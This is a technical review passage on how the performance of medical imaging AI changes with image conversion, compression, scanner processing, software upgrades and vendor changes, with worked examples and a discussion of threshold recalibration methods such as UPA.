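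In *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, Buturović (2026) converted DICOM chest X-rays by correcting the polarity, rescaling the pixel values using each image's own minimum and maximum, and reducing the image to 8 bits. This pipeline would give a network trained on the equalised MIMIC-CXR copies images with a different contrast from those it was trained on, even if both came from the same DICOM files.

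A single test set can also mix conversion methods. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* tested CheXNet, a chest X-ray network, on converted DICOM files. The researchers used the window in the file header if there was one and the minimum and maximum pixel values if there was not, so two patients with similar X-rays could get images with different contrast. The paper also gives the window as the centre plus or minus half the centre, when it should be plus or minus half the width. With a centre of 2,000 and a width of 3,000, the correct range is 500 to 3,500, but the printed formula gives 1,000 to 3,000. This may be only a typing error.

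*WindowNet* (2023) comes closest to measuring how much the reduced files lower performance. The study compared chest X-ray classifiers trained on 12-bit images with classifiers trained on 8-bit images. Across 14 labels, the average AUC was 0.772 with 12 bits and 0.759 with 8. AUC was higher with 12 bits for twelve of the labels, and slightly higher with 8 bits for collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and fluid around the lungs.

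The researchers also tried fixed windows. The best one for lung lesions raised the AUC from 0.682 to 0.720, but even the best one for fractures lowered it from 0.710 to 0.706. They picked the best window for each label based on these results, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

Each model in the 8-bit comparison was trained for its own bit depth, so the difference of 0.013 estimates how much useful information 8-bit images lose. It does not measure how much worse a network trained on JPEG copies would perform on DICOM data. Measuring this would require running the same weights on both versions, and researchers do not seem to have published such a test for chest X-rays. The drop in performance could well be larger than 0.013, because the change in contrast would be new to the network.

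### JPEG compression

JPEG divides an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Strong compression blurs small details and leaves visible block edges. *SysNoise* explains that libraries such as Pillow, OpenCV and FFmpeg decode the same JPEG file to slightly different pixel values, partly because some use a faster approximation.

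Early public COVID-19 image collections were often heavily compressed. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) lists sets of 8-bit images, most with a JPEG quality of 75, and notes that conversion from DICOM had discarded information about how the machine made each image. Without the DICOM header, later users cannot check the polarity, the window or the original bit depth.

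The most careful test with fixed weights comes from pathology, where scanners photograph tissue on glass slides. In *Lossy DICOM conversion may affect AI performance*, Mayer, Fliedner and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise cancer on slides from a public archive. They then tested the networks on slides from their own hospital in Frankfurt, once in the scanner's format and once after conversion to DICOM. The original files were already JPEG-compressed at quality 80, and conversion compressed them again. A pathologist and several scientists could not see any difference between the original and converted images.

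The researchers tested 64 combinations of training set, resolution and network, and trained each one 50 times. In 59 combinations, conversion made no significant difference to accuracy or AUC. The largest drop, about 4% in accuracy and 0.07 in AUC, was in a classifier built on Virchow, a large pathology model, and trained on only 17 bladder slides. Some of the other significant changes were improvements.

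This is good evidence of robustness, but the repeated training runs appear to use the same Frankfurt slides for testing, so the statistics reflect variation between runs better than variation between patients. The converter that used a higher quality setting of 90 caused significant differences more often than the one that used the original 80. Mayer and colleagues suggest that repeating the original settings is preferable, but the two converters also joined the image tiles differently, so the quality setting may not be the only cause.

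Stronger compression can also be harmless up to a point. *Quality control stress test for deep learning-based diagnostic model in digital pathology* used one cancer model's output at JPEG quality 80 as the reference, which set the F1 score at that quality to 1.0. The score stayed above 0.95 down to a quality of 15, then fell suddenly. Blur did damage much earlier, and the model missed 2,476 of 50,000 tumour patches at a blur level that pathologists still found tolerable. *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification*, a study of wrist fractures, also found a network more sensitive to blur than to JPEG compression.

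### Screenshots and exports for general-purpose models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most accept ordinary 8-bit pictures, so someone has to choose a window before giving the model a CT scan. MedGemma's developers used three windows, one for each of the red, green and blue channels of a single picture. If a hospital instead copies one grey image into all three channels, the model runs without an error message but receives a kind of CT picture it was not trained on.

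*XGLASS* (2026) describes a similar test with fixed weights. The researchers asked MedGemma-4b-it and Lingshu-7B, another medical model, whether single chest CT slices showed a given finding. The input used either three windows in separate channels or one wide window, from −1024 to 1024 HU, copied into all three channels. With either input, selecting promising slices beforehand gave better F1 scores than screening every slice, although each model's own scores may still have differed between the two inputs.

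*ABRA* (2026) is a benchmark for AI agents that operate a radiology viewer. An agent can take a screenshot, which includes toolbars and any marks on the image, or use a tool that prepares a slice from the DICOM data in one of six ways. *ABRA* recommends the DICOM tool for interpretation. But each task description names the right way to prepare the slice, so the benchmark does not test whether an agent would choose correctly in a hospital.

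Photographing a monitor loses more image information than exporting the file digitally. *VisionCAD* (2025) tested such photographs with a specialised chest X-ray classifier on MIMIC-CXR. The mean AUC over 14 conditions was 0.799 on the original images and 0.728 on the photographs. Restoring the photographs with software raised it to 0.788, recovering about 85% of the loss. Photographing also changes sharpness and geometry, so the drop of 0.071 is not due to pixel values alone.

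The output of general-purpose models can also change with how a scan is presented, even when every pixel stays the same. In *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations*, Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues (2026) gave four models brain MRI slices from 90 patients. Half had a glioblastoma, a tumour that starts in the brain, and half had a tumour that had spread there from elsewhere. The researchers then reversed the order of the slices, which could happen in practice if software sorts the files in the opposite order. The table gives percentages of patients.

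| Model | Correct, T1 with contrast | Answer changed by reversal | Correct, T2 | Answer changed by reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.0 | 11.1 | 63.3 | 21.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 5.6 | 52.2 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60.0 | 7.8 | 45.6 | 16.7 |
| MedGemma-27B | 63.6 | 23.9 | 47.8 | 48.9 |

Medical training did not make MedGemma more stable. The model also changed its answer for 59.1% of patients on the T1 scans when the researchers swapped the order of the two diagnoses in the question. The T2 figures are less informative, because always giving the same diagnosis would score 50%, and only Gemini-2.5-Pro scored clearly above that. Some changes may also be ordinary variation between runs, which hosted models can show even at the setting that minimises randomness. Newer versions of several of these models may behave differently.

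Adding the lost header information back as text can also make a model's decisions depend on how it receives that text. *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts* (2026) asked vision-language models to check pairs of CT images for defects and gave them a header summary that falsely described each pair as complete. The models' decisions depended on whether the summary came with the images or in a second message, after the models had judged the images without it.

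## Processing inside the scanner and the effect of software upgrades

Imaging machines process each image before storing it, so a hospital can convert its files correctly and still send a model unfamiliar images. The manufacturer's software upgrades can change this processing. In a Scottish screening programme, an upgrade to the breast X-ray machines roughly tripled the share of women an unchanged AI model would have called back.

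### What the machine does to its signal

X-ray machines commonly sharpen edges by unsharp masking. The software makes a blurred copy of the image, subtracts it from the original to isolate the fine detail, and adds a multiple of that detail back:

output = I + a × (I − B)

Unsharp masking sharpens an image by replacing each pixel value I with I + a(I − B), where B is the blurred value and a is the strength of the sharpening. Suppose a row of pixels steps from 100 to 140, and the blur averages each pixel with its two neighbours. The last dark pixel has a blurred value of 113.3 and the first bright pixel has one of 126.7. With a = 1.5, they become 80 and 160, so the step doubles from 40 to 80. Pixels further away keep their values, which leaves a thin dark line and a thin bright line along the edge. If a network was trained on lightly sharpened X-rays, its training images may have had no such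 lines around nodules.

Mammography (breast X-ray) machines also adjust the contrast and even out the brightness between the thick centre of the breast and its thin margin.

A CT scanner measures X-ray shadows of the body from many angles. The classic method of turning them into a slice, filtered back-projection, splits each shadow into spatial frequencies and multiplies the strength of each frequency f by

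|f| × W(f)

The factor |f| prevents the blur that simply adding the shadows together would cause. The reconstruction kernel determines W(f). A soft kernel weakens the high frequencies and gives a smooth image, while a sharp kernel preserves or boosts them, which shows fine structures in bone and lung but adds a lot of noise. Hospitals often reconstruct one scan with both kernels and archive both images, so automatic routing can send a model the wrong one. The header can record the kernel, but makers use their own code names, which do not show how kernels from different makers compare.

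MRI scanners can filter k-space directly. Weakening the outer frequencies suppresses noise and the false ripples beside sharp edges, but blurs the image slightly. Other options reduce the brightness differences caused by the receiver coils, correct distortion, or remove noise with a neural network. Hospitals can switch many of these on or off themselves.

### Why the unprocessed image is rarely available

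Mammography machines can store both the FOR PRESENTATION image, which radiologists read, and the FOR PROCESSING image. Siemens Healthineers' *MAMMOMAT B.brilliant VA10 DICOM Conformance Statement* (2023) lists both among the files the machine can create and send. But most hospitals do not keep the FOR PROCESSING image. In *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*, Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) give storage costs as the reason in the UK's breast screening programme.

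A 24 × 29 cm mammography detector with 70-micrometre pixels produces about 14 million values per image, or 28 megabytes at two bytes per value. With four images per woman, keeping the unprocessed versions for 50,000 women would take nearly 6 terabytes before compression. Many hospitals can afford this storage today, but radiologists do not need the unprocessed images for their daily work. A hospital that doesn't keep them can't apply new processing software to old exposures to find out how an upgrade affects a model.

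The model's developer may not learn about an upgrade, and the image file contains little information about it. DICOM allows an image to keep the label ORIGINAL after unsharp masking, and other companies may be unable to interpret the scanner manufacturer's private fields. A standard header field can record the scanner's software version, but not what changed in that version.

Makers also replace whole image formats. Hologic, a major maker of mammography machines, has used two formats, C-View and Intelligent 2D, for synthetic mammograms, which software calculates from a series of X-rays taken at different angles. *Head-to-head comparisons of breast density assessment models using deep learning* cites this example and warns that such variations could influence a model.

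### The same exposure with and without processing

The most direct evidence on scanner processing comes from exposures available in both raw and processed versions. In *Deep learning-based breast region segmentation in raw and processed digital mammograms*, Verboom, Caballo and colleagues (2023) trained a network to outline the breast and chest muscle, using processed mammograms and some scanned films. They then tested it on both versions of 406 exposures. The table gives the average Dice scores.

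| Maker | Processed | Unprocessed |
|---|---|---|
| Hologic | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| IMS Giotto | 0.97 | 0.59 |
| Siemens | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| GE | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.68 |

The patients, detectors and reference outlines were identical, so only the processing can explain the drop. Adding unprocessed images to the training data raised the Dice score on such images to 0.95. The unprocessed images therefore contained enough information for the task, but the first network had not learned to use it in that form.

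Removing all the processing is a much bigger change than a typical software upgrade, so an upgrade would probably reduce this network's performance less. But the effect differed between scanner makers, and a developer who tested only GE images would have found a loss of 0.07 and might have concluded that processing matters little.

### The upgrade in Grampian

In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023) discovered the effect of an upgrade while testing whether a commercial model would work in the breast screening programme of NHS Grampian, in north-east Scotland. They collected 55,916 screening examinations of women aged 50 to 70 from April 2016 to March 2019, after excluding 3.9% on the AI company's advice. Radiologists had found 450 cancers at screening, and another 156 appeared between screening rounds (interval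 cancers).

All the images came from five Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines, with no known differences between them when the study began. The model, Mia 2.0.1 from Kheiron Medical Technologies, scores each examination from 0 to 1 and did not change during the study. Kheiron had calibrated it on machines from several makers, including an older Hologic model, but had never evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. The company ran the model without access to the diagnoses, and university researchers analysed the scores.

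The model's AUC was 0.95, but at Kheiron's preset threshold of 0.1117 it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the radiologists had recalled 5.0%. The researchers then gave Kheiron 16,204 examinations, from which it calculated a threshold of 0.2938 for the site.

With this threshold, the monthly recall rate rose suddenly on four of the machines, at a different time on each. A change in the women attending would probably have affected all the machines at about the same time. The researchers found from the image headers that the increases coincided with an upgrade of the mammography software from version 1.7 to 1.8. According to their analysis code, the upgrade took place around September 2016 on one machine and between February and May 2019 on the other three. The fifth machine, a mobile unit, was not upgraded during the study.

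| Measure | Software 1.7 | Software 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Model's monthly recall rate | 8.3–13.2% | 23.8–38.6% |
| First human reader's monthly recall rate | 3.8–6.9% | 2.5–7.9% |
| First human reader's sensitivity | 85.4% | 87.9% |
| First human reader's specificity | 95.1% | 95.6% |

Based on the paper's counts, the first reader's overall recall rate was 5.5% before the upgrade and 4.9% after it, so whatever changed in the images evidently did not disrupt the radiologists' reading. The monthly rates had a wider range under version 1.8, probably because of small numbers, since the month with the highest rate had only 164 examinations.

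De Vries and colleagues report that the upgrade included several enhancements that may affect the images, but they could not tell which one raised the scores. They also had no exposures processed with both versions. Still, the staggered dates and steady human recall rate make the software a much more likely cause than a change in patients.

The upgrade does not explain most of the 47.7% recall rate at the preset threshold, because only 10,256 of the 55,916 examinations took place after an upgrade. Even if the model had recalled all of those women, it would have had to recall 36% of the others to reach 47.7% overall. The preset threshold was therefore far too low for this programme even under version 1.7, perhaps because the model had never been calibrated for this type of machine.

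Kheiron then calculated a separate threshold for each software version, choosing the value at which sensitivity and specificity were closest to equal. The thresholds were 0.2712 for version 1.7 and 0.4319 for version 1.8. An examination with a score of 0.35 would therefore lead to a recall under the old software but not under the new. The data included few cancers from after the upgrade, so the researchers supplied another 35 from the first machine to be upgraded.

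They tested the two thresholds on 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set them. The model's recall rate was 13.0%, and the first reader's was 5.4%. The model flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening and the first reader flagged 261, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.067). The model also flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed or which were not yet visible.

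The new thresholds made the model's recall rate more stable, but it still ranged from 11.9% to 15.5% across the five machines, and de Vries and colleagues found the differences statistically significant. The highest rate came from the mobile unit, which contributed only 839 examinations, but another machine with almost 10,000 had a rate of 14.5%. All these rates were above the UK standard of under 9%, which applies to two readers with a third to settle disagreements.

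The threefold increase comes from one model in one programme, so it may not be typical of upgrades. But it shows that an upgrade can greatly change a model's decisions while radiologists notice nothing unusual. The AUC of 0.95 did not reflect this change because AUC does not depend on the decision threshold.

### An upgrade that helped some models

New scanner software can also improve a model's results. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) studied shear wave elastography in *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*. This ultrasound technique measures how fast a vibration travels through tissue. The vibration travels faster in stiff tissue, and cancers tend to be stiffer than benign lumps. A software update had extended the range of speeds the machine could measure.

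The researchers trained four kinds of model on 1,288 patients whose lumps had been measured with the old software. They tested the models on another 385 patients, 124 of whom had cancer, whose lumps had been measured with both versions. In these same lumps, the average speed in the first measurement was 2.95 metres per second with the old software and 4.80 with the new, an increase of 63%.

| Model | AUC, old software | AUC, new software |
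|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| XGBoost (many small decision trees) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS (a curve made of straight pieces) | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The researchers left the fourth model, a support vector machine, out of the main comparison because its predicted probabilities did not match the observed frequencies.

Cai and colleagues suggest that the structure of the models explains the difference. In logistic regression, the score moves in only one direction as the speed rises, so the model can benefit if the new software separates stiff cancers more clearly from softer lumps. A MARS curve can change direction between its pieces, which means a cancer with a higher speed may get a lower score. This explanation remains a guess because the paper does not show the fitted curves.

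The researchers also trained all three models on patients with three real measurements, but for the test patients they produced the third by averaging the first two. Because this affected both software versions equally, it cannot explain why the versions differed. A bigger limitation is that the inputs were measured speeds and patient details such as age, not images, so the results are weak evidence of how a neural network would respond to new image processing.

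A hospital might also have needed a new decision threshold, even though the AUCs improved. Because speeds were 63% higher on average, the models may have assigned higher probabilities of cancer to many benign lumps as well, while still ranking the patients better.

### From one maker's machines to another's

Replacing a machine with one from another maker usually changes more than a software upgrade does, because it changes the detector as well as the processing. Hickman and colleagues trained networks to identify women with dense breasts, defined as the densest quarter. They used mammograms from 10,156 women without cancer and took the reference density from commercial software.

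A network trained on Hologic images had an AUC of 0.98 on other Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images, which is little better than guessing. A network trained on GE images reached 0.97 on GE images but only 0.68 and 0.63 on images from the other two makers. Five more networks trained on separate sets of Hologic images all scored between 0.974 and 0.982 on the Hologic test set, so random variation in training cannot account for these drops.

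The study could not separate the effect of processing from that of the detector. Hologic and Siemens machines use selenium detectors with 70-micrometre pixels, while the GE machines use a different material and 100-micrometre pixels. The Hologic network transferred well only to Siemens images, which suggests that the detector is at least part of the cause. The remaining drop from 0.98 to 0.90 could come from processing, but the women with Siemens images were also older and had denser breasts.

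The effect also depends on the task. When Verboom and colleagues left one maker of digital machines out of training at a time, the Dice score for outlining the breast changed by −0.07 to +0.02. Training on images from several other makers probably helped. The outline of a breast also stays recognisable when the contrast changes, whereas density is judged from how bright the tissue looks.

Commercial models can have the same problem. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran iCAD's ProFound AI 3.1 on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. The model scores each examination from 0 to 100. The researchers first used a threshold of 23 for all machines, then chose a separate threshold for each machine.

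| Machine | Median score | Flagged at 23 | Sensitivity at 23 | Own threshold | Sensitivity at own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Inspiration | 10 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 | 87.8% |
| GE Pristina | 8 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 | 90.5% |
| Philips L50 | 3 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 | 77.1% |

Scores from the Philips machine were about 10 points lower on average than those from the other two, even after adjustment for age, breast density and other characteristics of the women. The radiologists, working in pairs without the model, had a sensitivity of 94.3% on the Philips images, so most of these cancers were visible. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The company had nevertheless licensed the product for all three machines in the study.

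The Philips results are based on only 35 cancers, and Blum and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same images they used to measure performance. The model's true sensitivity on Philips images could therefore be well above or below 77.1%. The researchers also can't say whether processing, the detector or something else lowered the scores.

Whether an error raises or lowers the model's scores affects how soon anyone notices it. The Grampian upgrade raised them, and a clinic that suddenly had to recall a third of its patients would investigate within weeks. Low scores on the Philips machine would have led to missed cancers, some of which might not be found until the next screening round.

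### Differences that arise before processing

The X-ray exposure also varies, and processing cannot always compensate. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025), from a team led by William Lotter, examined seven factors, including the machine version, the exposure and how firmly the machine compressed the breast. The researchers tested the 11 best models from a public competition, and an ensemble of them, on 28,278 mammograms, 324 of which had a cancer diagnosis within a year.

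AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads* reports that the ensemble's sensitivity and specificity were both 76.9%, while the radiologists' were 79.3% and 88.7%. When the exposure was one standard deviation higher, the ensemble's specificity was 4.5 percentage points lower, but the radiologists' did not change significantly. For 1,000 women without cancer, this would mean about 45 more false alarms from the ensemble. When compression was stronger, the radiologists' specificity was 1.3 points lower, and the ensemble's did not change significantly.

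These are associations, and machines usually deliver more radiation to thick or dense breasts. The researchers adjusted for several clinical factors, but some of the effect may still come from the women rather than the images. The study also means that machines can differ in more than their processing. If a hospital changes its exposure settings during a software upgrade, either the new settings or the new software could cause a later rise in recalls.

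### MRI, X-ray and CT compared

*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) trained separate networks on images from different scanner makers or groups of makers, then tested each network on images from its own group and from the other. Between the two tests, AUC fell by an average of 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. The table breaks these averages down by data set.

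| Data set and task | Type | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate, tumour present | MRI | −0.161 |
| Breast, advanced tumour | MRI | −0.034 |
| Chest, enlarged heart | X-ray | −0.067 |
| Kidney, tumour present (one direction only) | CT | −0.056 |
| Lung nodules, malignancy | CT | −0.040 |
| Head and neck, tumour present | CT | −0.017 |
| Throat cancer, papillomavirus status | CT | +0.008 |

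The ranking depends heavily on prostate MRI. Without it, the average loss for MRI would be 0.034, about the same as for lung nodules on CT. The only X-ray collection comes from one Brazilian hospital, where the AUC fell by 0.116 in one direction and 0.018 in the other. Seven data sets with different tasks cannot show how vulnerable each type of scan is in general.

The largest single loss is also partly due to harder images. A network trained on Siemens prostate scans had an AUC of 0.791 on other Siemens scans and 0.505 on scans from other makers' machines, a drop of 0.286. But even a network trained on the other makers' scans reached only 0.692 on them, 0.187 higher than the Siemens-trained network. The scans came from three Dutch centres, so some of that 0.187 gap may also reflect differences in hospitals and patients.

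The paper attributes the ranking to how much the scanner settings vary. This is plausible for MRI, where the settings directly alter the contrast between tissues. In a simple model of a T2 scan, the signal falls with the echo time TE, the delay before the scanner measures it:

signal ∝ e^(−TE/T2)

T2 is a property of the tissue. If two otherwise identical tissues have T2 values of 80 and 100 milliseconds, the second is 22% brighter than the first at an echo time of 80 milliseconds and 35% brighter at 120 milliseconds. Multiplying all the pixel values by the same number does not change these percentages.

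In CT, the Hounsfield scale keeps the average value of a tissue roughly comparable across machines, but it does not standardise sharpness or noise, which depend on the reconstruction kernel. This affects a standard measure of emphysema, a disease that destroys lung tissue, which is the share of lung voxels below −950 HU. Suppose healthy lung averages −860 HU under both a soft and a sharp kernel, and the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 HU under the soft kernel and 90 HU under the sharp one. Only 0.1% of the voxels fall below −950 HU with the soft kernel, but 16% do with the sharp kernel. The sharp kernel would therefore make the same healthy lungs appear to have lost about a sixth of their tissue.

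A network does not have to count voxels in this way, and one trained on both kernels might learn to ignore the noise. The 2024 experiment did not test this, because it divided the CT scans by maker rather than by kernel. Each group may have contained several kernels, so the networks may already have been trained on a mix. The small losses in performance suggest that a change of maker is often tolerable for CT, but they do not show that a network trained only on soft-kernel images would perform well on sharp-kernel ones.

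The CT averages may understate how much a single reconstruction setting can matter. Slice thickness is one such setting, and thicker slices alone made Soliman's lung nodule detector miss many more nodules. A comparable test for kernels would be to reconstruct each scan with a soft and a sharp kernel and run the same model weights on both. Scanners can produce both versions without exposing the patient to radiation again, as long as they still hold the raw measurements, which they usually delete soon after the examination. Hospitals that archive both versions would not need the raw measurements.

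## Decision thresholds: how a good AUC can hide a failure

An upgrade roughly tripled the mammography model's recall rate in Grampian, but the model's AUC did not reflect the change, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, not on how many of their scores exceed a fixed threshold.

### Why the AUC stays the same

The AUC is the probability that a random diseased patient's score, S_D, is higher than a random healthy patient's score, S_H. If new image processing changes every score s to h(s), and a higher old score always gives a higher new one, then h(S_D) > h(S_H) exactly when S_D > S_H, so the AUC stays the same. This holds whether the processing adds a constant to all the scores, doubles them or squeezes them together at one end of the scale.

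For a numerical example, let the scores of healthy women follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written N(0,1), and let those of women with cancer follow N(2,1). The difference S_D − S_H then has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x,

AUC = Φ(2/√2) = Φ(1.41) ≈ 0.92

A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the healthy women and Φ(2 − 1.645) = 64% of those with cancer. The table shows what happens if the processing moves all scores up or down by 0.5 and nobody changes the threshold. The last two rows assume 10,000 women, of whom 80 have cancer.

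| | Original scores | All scores +0.5 | All scores −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| False positive rate | 5.0% | 12.6% | 1.6% |
| Sensitivity | 64% | 80% | 44% |
| Cancers flagged | 51 | 64 | 35 |
| Healthy women flagged | 496 | 1,251 | 158 |

Raising the scores leads to 13 more detected cancers and 755 more false alarms. Some programmes might accept that trade-off, but nobody chose it. Lowering the scores leads to 16 more missed cancers, and the drop in false alarms could look like an improvement.

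The mismatch effect defined in the first section therefore depends on the metric M. For the upward shift, it is zero for AUC, 0.076 for specificity, and −0.165 for sensitivity, where it is negative because sensitivity rises.

AUC barely changes even when the shift affects only some of the images. Suppose a hospital has two machines, each of which examines half of the women with cancer and half of the healthy women, and an upgrade raises the scores on one machine by 0.5. Some healthy women from the upgraded machine now score higher than women with cancer from the other machine, but women with cancer from the upgraded machine are now easier to distinguish from healthy women from the other. The AUC for all the women falls only from 0.921 to 0.915.

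Statisticians distinguish a model's discrimination, which AUC measures, from its calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about x of every 100 patients with a score of x% should have the disease, according to *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*. The same paper argues that a model can improve on one property without giving up some of the other, contrary to a popular belief. Correcting shifted scores need not reduce discrimination.

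A processing change can also alter the ranking of patients. If it raises scores only for women with dense breasts, healthy women in that group may score higher than women with fatty breasts who have cancer. The AUC then falls, and no single threshold can restore the earlier combination of sensitivity and specificity.

### Thresholds carried from one maker's machines to another's

*Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* (Schurz, Solander and colleagues, 2025) measured how a badly chosen threshold affects three commercial models: Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and MammoScreen. The study used VAI.B, a Swedish platform that tests breast imaging AI on past screening examinations. Its main data set contained 7,790 examinations of women who were diagnosed with breast cancer within the next three years and 38,509 of women who were not.

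For each model, the researchers chose the threshold at which it found as many cancers as two radiologists reading together. They did this once with images from GE machines and once with images from Philips machines, then applied each threshold to the other maker's images. The table gives the relative change compared with using a threshold set on images from the same maker as the test images. The paper labels the models only by number.

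| Model | Cancers found, Philips threshold on GE images | False positive rate, Philips threshold on GE images | Cancers found, GE threshold on Philips images | False positive rate, GE threshold on Philips images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-1 | −30% | −78% | +33% | +442% |
| AI-2 | −13% | −39% | +11% | +63% |
| AI-3 | −33% | −70% | +33% | +436% |

A 442% increase would raise a false positive rate from 3% to 16%. The radiologists' overall sensitivity was 54%, which is low because the three-year definition includes many cancers that were not yet visible. If a model had the same sensitivity, a relative loss of a third would lower it to about 36%, and a relative gain of a third would raise it to about 72%.

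A mismatch in maker mattered more than any other mismatch in the study. Setting the threshold on an unrepresentative mix of ages changed the number of cancers found by between −0.2% and +27%, and an unrepresentative mix of breast densities changed it by +1% to +16%. Combining healthy women from early years with cancers from later years raised the number found by 17% to 19% and roughly doubled the false positive rate. Schurz and colleagues attribute this effect mainly to changes in machine models and software versions.

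The comparison between makers does not isolate the effect of scanner processing. Östergötland used Philips machines, while Södermanland and Västmanland used GE, so any other difference between Östergötland and the other two regions could also affect the comparison. Detectors, exposure settings, machine models and software versions could all contribute. So could the radiologists, because the researchers tied each threshold to the number of cancers the radiologists found. If radiologists in Östergötland found a smaller share of cancers, the Philips threshold would be higher even with identical images. Age, breast density and the proportion of women with cancer were similar across the sites, so differences among the women are unlikely to be the main cause. The models' AUCs also differed significantly between the two GE regions, so the maker alone does not explain all the variation.

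The ranking changed too, unlike in the worked example. All three models had a significantly higher AUC on Philips images than on GE images. A hospital that switched between the two makers would therefore need a new threshold, and even that would not exactly restore the old performance.

All three models needed a higher threshold for Philips images than for GE images. In the Swiss study by Blum and colleagues, the iCAD model needed a much lower threshold for the Philips machine. The two studies chose their thresholds differently and may have involved different Philips machines, but the contrast suggests that a hospital cannot reuse a threshold correction developed for another product.

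Even the mixed data set that the researchers treat as representative is unbalanced by maker. Philips machines took 35% of its examinations with cancer but only 20% of those without. In the full 2017 set, Philips's shares were 43% of examinations with cancer and 48% of those without. If a model gives Philips images higher scores, the imbalance in the mixed set raises its AUC there, much as the difference between hospitals did for the pneumonia model of Zech and colleagues. The imbalance does not affect the table above, where each comparison uses images from one maker.

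### Correcting the scores without diagnoses

Setting a new threshold in the way Schurz and colleagues did requires known cancers, and a screening programme may wait years for enough of them. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose a correction that uses only the scores. They call it Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA). It has three steps:

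1. Collect the model's scores on a reference set, for which the threshold is known to work, and on recent images from the new or upgraded machine. For both sets, calculate the cumulative distribution F(s), the share of scores at or below s.
2. Build a map from new scores to reference scores that matches these shares, h(s) = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s)), and join its points with straight lines.
3. Pass every later score from that machine through h and compare the result with the old threshold.

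Suppose 90% of the new scores are below 0.60 and 95% are below 0.70, while 90% of the reference scores are below 0.40 and 95% are below 0.50. The map turns 0.60 into 0.40 and 0.70 into 0.50, and a score halfway between them, 0.65, becomes 0.45. In the bell-curve example, the map would subtract 0.5 from every score and restore both original error rates. The map never reverses the order of two scores, so it doesn't change the machine's AUC.

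Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-50 that they had trained to find cancer on mammograms. They set its threshold at the point where sensitivity equals specificity, using 3,221 British cases from Hologic machines. They then applied the model to images from three other makers' machines, using 1,000 cases to fit the map and 2,500 different ones to test it, and repeated this 500 times with new random samples. The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1.

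| Machines | Country | Youden's index before UPA | Youden's index after UPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto | Hungary | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens | UK | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE | UK | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Youden's index more than doubled on the IMS Giotto machines and did not improve on the other two. The researchers nevertheless report that sensitivity and specificity had diverged on all three, and that UPA largely reversed this. The index is a poor measure of such divergence because it changes little near its maximum. In the bell-curve example, sensitivity and specificity are both 84% at a threshold of 1. If all scores rise by 0.2, the index falls only from 0.68 to 0.67, but the false positive rate grows by a third, from 16% to 21%.

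UPA also made the scores more usable as probabilities. The average gap between the predicted probability and the observed frequency of cancer was 0.13 on the reference set. In the example of a new scanner, it was 0.29 before alignment and 0.14 after. Changing only the threshold would have corrected the yes-or-no decisions but left the gap unchanged. Even 0.13 is large for a screening population, possibly because 22.7% of the training images showed cancer, compared with 2.5% in the reference set.

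The researchers also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the Hologic images from a certain week onwards. The balance between sensitivity and specificity changed abruptly, and UPA soon restored it. They refitted the UPA map each week to the 500 cases from the previous two weeks, so in the first week after the upgrade it was based only on old images and did not correct the change. By the third week it was based only on new ones. A hospital that knows the date of an upgrade could rescore a batch of new images before acting on the results. Sharpening is only one of the changes an upgrade can make, and the study did not include a real upgrade like the one in Grampian.

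About 250 unlabelled cases, or 1,000 images, were enough to restore the balance on all the mammography sets. A busy screening centre collects that many in about a week. A stricter threshold probably needs more. If a programme wants to flag 5% of women, only about 12 cases in a sample of 250 will be above the threshold. The estimated share then has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so the programme could easily end up flagging 4% or 6%. UPA did maintain 90% specificity when the researchers tested it, but flagging 5% requires a higher threshold, where there are fewer scores to fit the map.

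In the published *Peer Review File*, one reviewer doubted that matching distributions could work in general, arguing that machines from different makers also change the AUC, which no remapping of scores can repair. The researchers replied that their model's AUC was about 0.89 on all four makers' machines. The reviewer's objection does apply to some other models. The AUC differed between makers for all three commercial models in the VAI.B data, and it fell sharply for the breast density networks of Hickman and colleagues.

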